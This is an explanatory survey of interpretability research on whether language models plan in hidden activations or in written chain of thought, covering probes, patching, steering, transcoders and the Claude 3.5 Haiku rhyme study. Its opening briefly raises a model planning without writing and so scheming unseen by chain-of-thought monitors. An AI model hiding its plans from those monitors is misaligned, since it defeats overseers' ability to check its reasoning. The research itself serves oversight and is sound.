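# Internal and Externalised Planning in Language Models: Telling a Plan Held in Activations from One Written in the Chain of Thought

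## What a plan is and where a language model can keep it

A language model plans when it chooses its current words to prepare for something it will write later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, the conclusion of an argument, or the last function call in a piece of code. The model is a neural network that writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time, and it can keep a plan in two places. It can write the plan out before the answer, as an outline or a stretch of reasoning, or it can hold the plan in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which readers of the output can't see.

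The difference matters in practice because reading what a model writes before it answers has become one of the main ways of checking on it. Hanna and Ameisen warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a model that planned without writing could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text. Planning in these networks is also a scientific puzzle, because developers train them to predict the next piece of text, a task that doesn't seem to require a plan.

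### How a hidden state outlasts its token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information already at its own position. Each part adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model samples the next token from these probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers computed along the way, at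 every layer and token position, are the model's activations, or hidden states.

Those numbers stay in use after the pass ends. At each attention layer, the network computes two more vectors for the current token, a key that indexes the information there and a value that holds it, and caches both. When the model processes a later token, the attention layer computes a query vector, compares it with the cached keys, and adds the values whose keys match best to the later token's residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "Michael Jordan plays". Attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the association with basketball. Attention then copies that association to "plays", where it raises the probability of "basketball".

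For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 attention links from earlier tokens into the prediction at the 101st token (8 attention heads in each layer, times 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. A representation that arises at one token can therefore affect the text much later, even if the model never writes it out. Training somewhat encourages this, because later predictions draw on each hidden state. Wu, Morris and Levine explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) that the training procedure therefore adjusts the weights behind that state to reduce the error at later tokens as well as the current one.

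Within a model's activations, information can move to later tokens and higher layers, but not to lower layers. A result that first appears in the thirtieth layer at one position can reach the layers above the thirtieth at later positions, but it cannot reach the fifth layer at any position through activations alone.

### Text as the way back down

Information from a model's later layers can return to its earlier layers through the output. Each token the model produces joins the input and enters the network at the bottom layer, so every layer can use what the token expresses. In a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, the model uses this loop to write an intermediate result and then compute further with that result as part of its input.

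Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest serial computation a model can perform without readable text in between. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, it grows as *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so it increases in proportion to the number of layers but only slowly with the length of the text. Their upper bounds are 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has some 27 times the parameters but a bound only about 2.6 times as high. They also cite a result from complexity theory that, if widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard formal version of the planning problem. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do a lot of planning within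 one forward pass. This argument applies to long and intricate plans and does not rule out small ones, such as a single word chosen a line ahead.

The argument also depends on the architecture. Some newer designs pass hidden states back into the network alongside the tokens or in place of them, so a plan could pass through the network many times without being put into words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that their version of the measure has grown only slowly across openly available models in recent years, but that such recurrent designs could raise it a lot. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on statements from the developers. Sheffield and colleagues report one from OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

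### Two conditions for a plan

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens that come before the goal. The planning is implicit if the representations are in the hidden activations and explicit if they are in the model's output. It is successful if the representations help to cause the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal more likely.

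A plan is a representation of a later goal that causes the model to choose steps towards that goal and to reach it. An internal plan, also called latent or implicit, is held in hidden activations. An externalised plan is written in tokens, either in the chain of thought or in the answer. The opposite of planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses each token based on the text so far, without a representation of a later goal guiding the choice.

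Hanna and Ameisen are stricter than Maar and colleagues in one respect. They build the causal requirement into forward planning itself. The representation must cause the model to produce the goal at least two tokens later, not just let an observer predict it. They also require backward planning, because they hold that planning means reasoning about the steps to a goal and that much of the earlier work had searched models only for the goal.

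Their test case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose that when the model has read as far as "Texas", a representation of "Austin" is already active at that position, and that when a researcher switches it off, the model no longer writes "Austin" two tokens later. This meets the test for forward planning. Backward planning requires that the Austin representation also helped to produce the "is" that comes before "Austin". Very probably it did not, and the researcher has only found an answer that became available before it was needed. The word "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital may be, and a model that had learned nothing about Austin would still write it.

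Without the backward condition, almost any fact recalled a little ahead of time would count as a plan, and the term would no longer distinguish planning from ordinary prediction. However, a test based on this condition can detect a plan only where the words in between could have varied with the goal. If grammar or habit fixes those words, a model will write the same thing with or without an active goal, and the test will be negative in both cases.

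### Hidden reasoning without a plan

A model can also take a step of reasoning in its activations without planning anything. The standard example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data.

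Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal components that contributed to the answer and found a group that represented Texas, between the components for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas components, the Texas components weakened, while those for naming a capital city stayed largely the same. When they suppressed the components for "capital", the reverse happened. They also ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which components represented California, and activated these in the original run while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step is therefore real in the sense that replacing Texas with California changed the answer to California's capital. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that leads to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

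Texas in this example is a premise, not a goal, because the model does not go on to write it or choose other words to lead up to it. The computation runs from question to answer within the forward pass, and the answer is the very next token, so there are no words in between for a goal to shape. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mainly distinguishes reasoning whose steps appear as text from reasoning whose steps are internal states. This distinction depends on where the steps are, regardless of whether there is a later goal. Hidden reasoning and planning can occur together. A hidden step might supply the goal ("Austin"), and the goal might then influence a whole clause written on the way to it, though only that influence would be planning.

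### Activations, text, both or neither

A model can keep a plan in two places, so there are four possible arrangements. The requests below and what happens inside the model in each case are invented.

Suppose a user asks for only one sentence, ending with the name of a fruit, and the model writes, "After lunch she cut the skin from a ripe mango." If a representation of "mango" was active before the sentence began and contributed to the choice of "cut the skin from", the plan was only in the activations. A sentence planned to end in "grapes" would have needed other words, perhaps "picked at a bunch of". If nothing specific to a fruit was active until just before the last word, and the model wrote "mango" only because it fit after "ripe", the model improvised.

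Another user asks for a three-day visit to Lisbon and tells the model to think first. In its chain of thought, the model assigns the castle to the first day, a trip to Sintra to the second and the aquarium to the third, then writes the itinerary from these notes. Here the plan is only in the text, provided that the model had not chosen anything for the third day before writing the note about it. Even then, hidden states carry the note's content forward once it is written, because a transformer can use its notes only through activations. But that content comes from the note, so replacing "aquarium" with "tile museum" in the note changes the itinerary too.

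A model can also hold a plan in both places. Suppose a user asks it to write notes and then a short detective story. The notes name the gardener as the culprit, but a representation of the gardener was already active before the model wrote them, and it keeps influencing the clues even if someone deletes that line from the notes. The two plans may also differ. If the notes name the gardener but the activations represent the cook as the culprit, someone reading the notes would expect the wrong ending.

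A model can also write text without a plan in either its activations or its chain of thought. For example, a user might type "milk, eggs, bread" and ask the model to continue the shopping list. Each new item can follow from the items already there. The list will still look sensible and even well organised, which is one reason the quality of a text is poor evidence of planning.

### What each tool can show

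Researchers have to work with the activations themselves to tell these arrangements apart. This work belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, separates methods that only describe a network from methods that intervene in it.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property out of activations. For the fruit sentence, the researcher would collect the activations at the last token of the request over many runs, pair each with the fruit that eventually appeared, and train the probe to predict the fruit from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the activations held that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Probes take little compute, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that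 they give no causal guarantee. The network may not use what the probe finds, so decoding a future word from activations is not enough to show that the model planned it.

Activation patching intervenes on a model by copying activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in the new context. If the output stays at "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this across many layers and positions.

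A test for planning must also let the model keep writing after the patch. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from the end of the request in a run that ended in grapes and inserts it into the mango run. If the new sentence ends in "grapes", that is evidence of forward planning, and if it also includes "a bunch of" before that word, there is evidence of backward planning too. A failed patch is much less informative, because the plan may be spread over several positions and the researcher changed only one. Interpreting a successful patch also requires assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists several that researchers often leave unstated, including that the patch has not activated a dormant parallel circuit that plays no part in the normal run.

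Steering dispenses with the second run and adds a chosen direction to the activations, so as to push the model towards a concept. Maar and colleagues get the direction from two groups of prompts, say questions whose answer is "heart" and questions whose answer is "eye". They average the activations over each group at one layer and one position, and subtract:

$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{2} - \bar{x}_{1})$$

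Here $\bar{x}_1$ is the average for the group whose answer they want to move away from, $\bar{x}_2$ is the average for the group whose answer they want to move toward, and $m$ is a multiplier, set to 1.5. They add $s$ at a single token near the end of the prompt and change nothing else. If the answer changes predictably several tokens later, they conclude that the model had a planning representation at the token where they added $s$. A planning site is a layer and position where such a change alters the planned outcome.

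That conclusion is reasonable but goes a little further than the experiment. Steering shows that a push at this point is enough to redirect the text, but not quite that the model's own choice normally passes through the same point. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test on small open models, found that the most effective position for steering was the one where a push in any direction had the largest effect, which is a reason for caution.

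All of these methods require some idea of what to look for. Transcoders help with that. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one MLP layer by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any given moment. Hanna and Ameisen write it as follows, with $h$ for the input of the MLP layer:

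$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The output $\tilde{h}'$ should be as close as possible to the real layer's output. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and ideally each feature responds to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. They can build a graph of which features drive which others. They can also set a feature to zero or multiply it (Hanna and Ameisen use a factor of five) and see what the model writes.

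Lindsey and colleagues used features of this kind to find Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and to find a rhyme word active before the model wrote the line ending in it. Their transcoder had 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reproduces the model only approximately, takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them, and by their own estimate gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the resulting graphs as hypotheses and rely on interventions in the original model to confirm them. A positive result confirmed this way can be quite convincing, but a negative result is weaker evidence because the method will miss a plan if the transcoder has no feature for it.

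### Reading a plan and finding one

Studying an externalised plan requires none of this equipment. Anyone can read the plan, and a researcher who wants to know what it does can change a word or delete a line and let the model continue. The edited notes are still ordinary text that the network can process normally. Another model can also write the itinerary from the Lisbon notes. An internal plan does not transfer this way. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, a new model that takes over a half-written line receives the tokens but has to compute its own hidden states from them, and may well work towards a different ending.

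A researcher looking for an internal plan does not know in advance which layer holds it, at which token, or in what form. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the search can be. Its criteria apply to one feature at one layer and one position. The feature has to point to a token that the model will write later, and subtracting the feature has to change the next token, change at least one token on the way, and remove the later token from the output. Checking every candidate for one prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, would mean covering 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 token positions. That is roughly 42 million tests, though the paper gives the product as 4.2 million. The researchers therefore first isolate the 20,000 to 30,000 candidates that account for most of a given prediction, then test these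 in clusters. This is a sensible shortcut, but it can miss a plan at any stage.

Interventions on activations are also harder to interpret than edits to text. If an intervention is too strong, the model produces nonsense, which may mean that the intervention removed a plan or only that it broke the network. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say". They use the same label when the supposed goal already appears in the prompt, because a feature for that word may simply reflect its presence there. Their criteria are looser than those of Maar and colleagues in one respect. They require only that some of the words leading up to the goal change, whereas Maar and colleagues test whether those words make the goal more likely. The stricter test is closer to what planning means, since a strong enough intervention will change the wording of almost any sentence.

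A written plan is much easier to identify than one held in activations, because it can be read. But reading it doesn't show whether the model follows it. When writing a mystery, the model may name the gardener as the culprit in its notes, yet write clues that point to the cook for reasons that lie in its activations.

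## Reading future text from hidden states

A simple way to look for an internal plan is to take a model's activations at one point in a text and try to predict from them what the model will write later. Researchers have done this for single tokens, the next paragraph and properties of whole responses, and their predictions usually beat chance. Some of them call this planning, but Hanna and Ameisen object that it isn't evidence of planning unless the model also uses the decoded information.

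### The next few tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic attempts to read future text from hidden states in *Future Lens*. They tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, reveals about the tokens after the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and they wanted to know whether the state at "in" also contains "York".

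One of their methods was a linear map that predicts a later token directly from the state. Another was a form of activation patching. They copied the state at "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let the model continue. If it wrote "New York City", the copied state had encoded that phrase. An arbitrary prompt may not draw this information out well, so they also trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of words, and left the model unchanged.

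The trained prompts worked best. With states from the middle layers, they recovered the model's own choice for the token after next in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts from how often pairs of tokens occur together. The success rate was 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when that confidence was above 90%. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", some of the later-layer states at "from" produced "Back to the Future".

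These figures somewhat overstate how well later tokens can be read from a single hidden state. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the patching experiments, the model also reads the tokens in between, so it has already read "New" when it predicts "York", and this partly explains its success. Pal and colleagues claimed only that hidden states encode information about later tokens, and did not call this planning.

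### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead, and they did call it planning. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
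- which animal appears in the continuation of a story
- which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether it ends up on the right side of the facts when it discusses a statement and then says if it agrees

The tests used eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had one fixed response to predict. The probes were small neural networks with a single hidden layer.

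In the animal task, for example, the model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add one sentence that introduced a new animal character. Dong and colleagues discarded responses that named several animals or named the animal in the first two words. For each model, they then kept only responses with the four most frequent animals, in equal numbers, so that a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

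The probes beat chance on all six properties. They also beat chance, with lower accuracy, on datasets they were not trained on, such as a different collection of maths problems. Within a family of models, probes on larger models predicted more accurately. Models asked to estimate the length of their own responses in advance did much worse than the probes. For the animal task and the correctness of answers, the researchers also applied probes at points along the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

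Dong and colleagues treat any non-trivial prediction of this kind as evidence of planning. But a claim about planning can hardly be supported without showing that the representations influence what the model writes, and they leave that question open in their discussion.

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) make the assumption explicit in *Parascopes*. Under their Planning Decodability Hypothesis, a model plans at a given scale if a researcher can decode information about content at that scale before the model generates it. They tested this mainly on paragraphs with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using activations from the blank line between paragraphs.

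They turned these activations into words in two ways. In the Continuation ParaScope, they gave a copy of the model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaced the activations there with the recorded ones, and let it write. In the autoencoder version, they trained a linear map from the activations to the vectors that a separate system, SONAR, uses to represent passages of text. SONAR's decoder then converted each vector into a paragraph. For comparison, they let the model write from an otherwise empty prompt with the first few tokens of the real paragraph. The table gives the average similarity, measured by a text-embedding model, between each method's output and the model's original paragraph.

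| Source of the paragraph | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the first five real tokens | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder ParaScope | 0.55 |
| Full original context, written afresh | 0.82 |

The activations at the blank line were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. Most of that information was about the topic. When a language model graded the results, 76% of the autoencoder paragraphs were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared more than the most basic details with the original. The Continuation ParaScope did better on details, at 15%, but missed the subject more often. Attempts to decode an outline of the entire document from the end of the prompt were less successful, producing outlines that roughly matched the subject but little else.

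Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the information appears. They had Gemma 2 9B write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and decoded the activations at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and attends mostly to the current paragraph. It needs the new topic at the blank line because the next token may well depend on it.

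### From decodable to planned

The argument that runs from results like these to an internal plan has four premises:

1. A decoder can predict something about later text from activations at an earlier point.
2. It can do so because the model has represented that later text, and not merely because the text so far gives it away.
3. The model uses this representation to produce the later text.
4. The model also uses it to choose the words that lead up to that text.

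Decoding experiments establish only that a decoder can predict later text. Hanna and Ameisen give two examples in which prediction succeeds without any plan. One is a model that always outputs the same token. A probe will predict its hundredth token perfectly from its first, though the model has prepared nothing. The other is a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, ... Its hidden state at "4" has to carry the number 4, since the model must add two to it, and a probe can learn that the token three steps later will be "10". But the model does not need to represent "10" at that point. The probe computes it from the current number and the rule.

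This is an instance of a general difficulty with probes, which is that training one adds a second learner to the experiment. A probe's score depends on what is in the activations and also on what the probe can compute from them. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, try to get around this by measuring mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

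$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=H(Z_B)-H(Z_B\mid Z_A)$$

Here $H(Z_B)$ is the entropy of $Z_B$, which measures the uncertainty about it, and $H(Z_B\mid Z_A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z_A$ is known. For instance, $Z_A$ might summarise the hidden states before the output begins and $Z_B$ those at some later token. If each takes two values equally often, the mutual information is one bit when they always match, because knowing one determines the other, and zero when they vary independently. Raw hidden states are far too large for this calculation, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train a network to compress each block of states into one entry from a fixed codebook, and then count how often pairs of entries occur together. The network is trained to reconstruct the states, not to predict the future text.

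In tests on an artificial grammar, path-finding tasks and ordinary text, the method showed that how far ahead the models look depends on the task. The states before the output share information with tokens well beyond the next one when the task requires looking further ahead, but mostly with tokens near the next one when local syntax is enough. Models trained to predict several tokens at once looked modestly further ahead than models trained on the next token alone.

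The states also contain information about correct continuations that the model doesn't write. In a maze with two valid routes, for example, the activations would carry traces of the route not taken. These traces could be a sign of planning, because a good planner compares alternatives before choosing one. But they could also mislead someone decoding the states, who might mistake the unused route for the model's plan.

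Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare mutual information values only within one experiment and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which state influenced the other. Early and late states can share information because the early ones shaped the late ones, or because the prompt shaped both.

### What the prompt gives away

The prompt influences both the early states and the response, which is a particular problem for the study by Dong and colleagues. Suppose a story begins with a girl walking to a pond. A frog or a duck is then much more likely to appear than a camel, so a probe that detects the pond in the activations will predict the animal fairly well even if the model has not yet settled on one. Other properties on their list have the same weakness, and a person could predict some of them from the prompt alone. A long and complicated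 maths problem tends to need more steps, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer.

One could check this by training the same probe on the activations of a different model that reads the prompt but doesn't write the response. If that probe did just as well, the information would come from the prompt and not from anything particular to the model that writes the response. For the classification tasks, Dong and colleagues compare their probes only with random guessing, which does not address this possibility. The probes' success across datasets doesn't address it either, because a prompt that mentions a pond makes a frog more likely to appear in the story, whichever dataset the prompt comes from.

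They do argue against simple correlation, because several properties are hard to decode in the early layers and become easier later, which they take as a sign that the model computes them. But a chat prompt typically ends with the same few formatting tokens whatever the user has asked. Little information about the request can have reached those tokens by the early layers, so a probe for its topic would presumably also become more accurate in later layers.

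### Replacing what the probe reads

The model may represent the later text without using that representation. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes decoded information that the model did not use, and studies of rhyme in open models have run into the same problem. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen use activation patching to check whether the model uses the representation in the animal task.

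They began by repeating the original experiment. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, had each model continue them, kept the cases with the four most common animals, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first, close to the original finding. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score.) The probes for two of the newer Qwen3 models reached around 0.6 at best, and those for the others stayed below 0.5.

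Then they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model responded to one prompt, they replaced its activations at the last token with those from the other prompt, in all layers at once, so everything the probe could have read there came from the other story. If the model relied on that information to choose its animal, it should have written the other story's animal.

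It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and the animal changed in fewer than 30%. A probe at the patched token would usually have predicted one animal while the model wrote another.

The experiment has limits, some of which Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge. The patch worked better on Llama 3 8B than on the other models. As with any failed patch, the choice might be stored at several positions. The first sentence of the original story was also still in the context, so the model could attend to it again at any later token. The result shows that the information at the position where the probe had succeeded was rarely enough to determine the animal, but it doesn't rule out a plan somewhere else in the prompt.

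Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task requires a plan. One of their examples continues a story about a family polishing their car with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage, tail wagging playfully." Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written the words before "fox" without having chosen an animal. In that case there would be no backward planning, even if a later experiment found a representation that did control the choice of animal.

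### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Hidden states clearly contain information about later text, whether or not that information amounts to a plan. Wu and colleagues ask how training puts it there and consider two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of it happens to be useful later too. For example, in a recipe that begins "Preheat the", recognising that the text is about baking helps the model predict "oven" now and "flour" three lines later.

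Ordinary training encourages both. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$. (The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to track each use separately.) The training signal is then a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ train the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The terms with $j>i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and only these can train it to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues delete the $j>i$ terms, which they call myopic training. The resulting model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training never adjusted those states to help predict later tokens, so any useful information in them is breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the amount by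 which this model's error exceeds that of a normally trained model, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

To check that transformers can pre-cache at all, they built a task that demands it. The model reads a sequence of random numbers $x_n$ and has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

where $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Most of the time, if $p$ is small, the model only has to repeat the current number. Occasionally it needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is too much for a small network to compute all at once. The efficient solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the model never needs it at that position.

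Two-layer transformers with normal training found this solution. At $p=0.3$ their normalised error was 0.003, against 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. At $p=0.01$, where a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, the normal models still had far lower error than the myopic ones (0.096 against 1.10). Linear probes confirmed that the sine of each number was present after the first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relationship with $x$ over these numbers, so their success here is evidence that the model computed it.

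On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the information small language models hold about later tokens.

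They also found that the gap widens with size in a series of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they suggest that the larger models plan ahead in a way that the small ones can't. However, all these models had been trained normally before the myopic training began. The experiment may therefore partly measure how much performance a model loses when it can no longer use what it has already learned, rather than how well it could have performed if its training had been myopic from the start.

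### Later tests of the two explanations

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a model that learns to compute a feature where it is useful will tend to compute it where it isn't. In their transformer, trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, probes could recover the state of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. The training signal for the irrelevant squares came from pre-caching and circuit sharing. A hidden state may therefore contain some decodable information only because the same weights compute it at other positions, where it is useful.

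Rofin and colleagues also repeated the myopic training on very small models that write children's stories and found a large gap, with an error of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. The texts and models differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but the result weakens the claim that small language models rely on breadcrumbs alone. Pre-caching mattered for a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is, but it did not seem to matter for grammar, since probes for parts of speech and sentence structure did about equally well on both kinds of model.

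For Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model too expensive to retrain, they estimated how far each feature serves later tokens. They removed the feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction for each later token $j$:

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects tokens after the next one, as a pre-cached feature would. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a hidden state, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the map relied on. If pre-caching were the reason later tokens could be decoded, the map should have relied on features with a high $Q$. However, the correlation between a feature's $Q$ and the map's reliance on it was negative at every distance. The features that help a decoder predict later tokens tend to be those the model uses for the next token.

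Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning as the source of look-ahead. It is good evidence about where the decodable information comes from, but it covers only one small model and one linear decoder. Whether it is also evidence against planning depends on how planning is defined. In the sine task, the model pre-caches without planning, since it stores values for later use but none of them is a goal or affects what the model outputs in between.

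A representation can also count as a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definitions but as breadcrumbs by those of Wu and colleagues. Suppose that a representation of "mango" leads a model to write "cut the skin from" before it names the fruit. In training, the same representation would have helped the model predict "cut" and "skin" in sentences about mangoes. Myopic training would not remove it, because it was already useful for predicting the next token.

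## The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The mango sentence is invented, but Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, found that features for possible rhyme words were already active before it began the second line, and changed those features to see what it would write instead. Much of the later work on internal plans starts from this experiment.

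The prompt consists of "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it takes the most probable token at each step.

### Two ways to write the second line

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after it. If the model improvises, it should combine rhyme and meaning only at the end of the line, where both raise the probability of "rabbit". No features specific to "rabbit" need to be active earlier, so interfering with "rabbit" at the line break should make no difference. If the model plans, features for the last word should be active at the start of the line, and changing them should change the ending and some of the words before it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected improvisation and had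 set out to show that the model didn't plan.

### Tracing back from "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the origin of "rabbit" with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token and the paths between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features and add back any difference between the features' output and the MLPs' real output. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. On that prompt, the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original.

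With those values held still, features affect one another linearly. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\rightarrow t}=a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct connections between the two. The input to any feature is the sum of the contributions that reach it, so the researchers can start at "rabbit" and work backwards. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. They therefore keep only those with the most influence on the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.

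In the graph for "rabbit", an important group of features was active on the newline token, before the second line began. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "it" and "eet". The rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, which fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted the output "rabbit".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme features, the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of their usual activation, so they depended mostly on the rhyme. A line about a carrot might also activate the "rabbit" features by association, without any plan, because they seem to be ordinary features that represent the word in any context. But an association with carrots wouldn't explain the "habit" features, which were active at the same position.

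Lindsey and colleagues also take the model's representation of two alternatives as a sign that it was planning and not simply predicting its own output. But a prediction can also be split between two words, so the effects of changing the features matter more as evidence.

### Changing the last word

In one set of tests, the researchers fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed features only at the newline. Without any changes, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. When they suppressed the features for both words, the most likely completion ("crab, it") reached only 7%, followed by "rat" at 6%.

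They then suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The most likely endings became "green" (17%), "gremlin green" (14%) and "rat's green" (10%).

They also intervened on the rhyme itself. When they suppressed the "it" rhyme, the model's most likely completions were "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which make sense as starving animals but don't rhyme. When they replaced it with features for an "ee" rhyme, the most likely completion was "chimpanzee" (42%).

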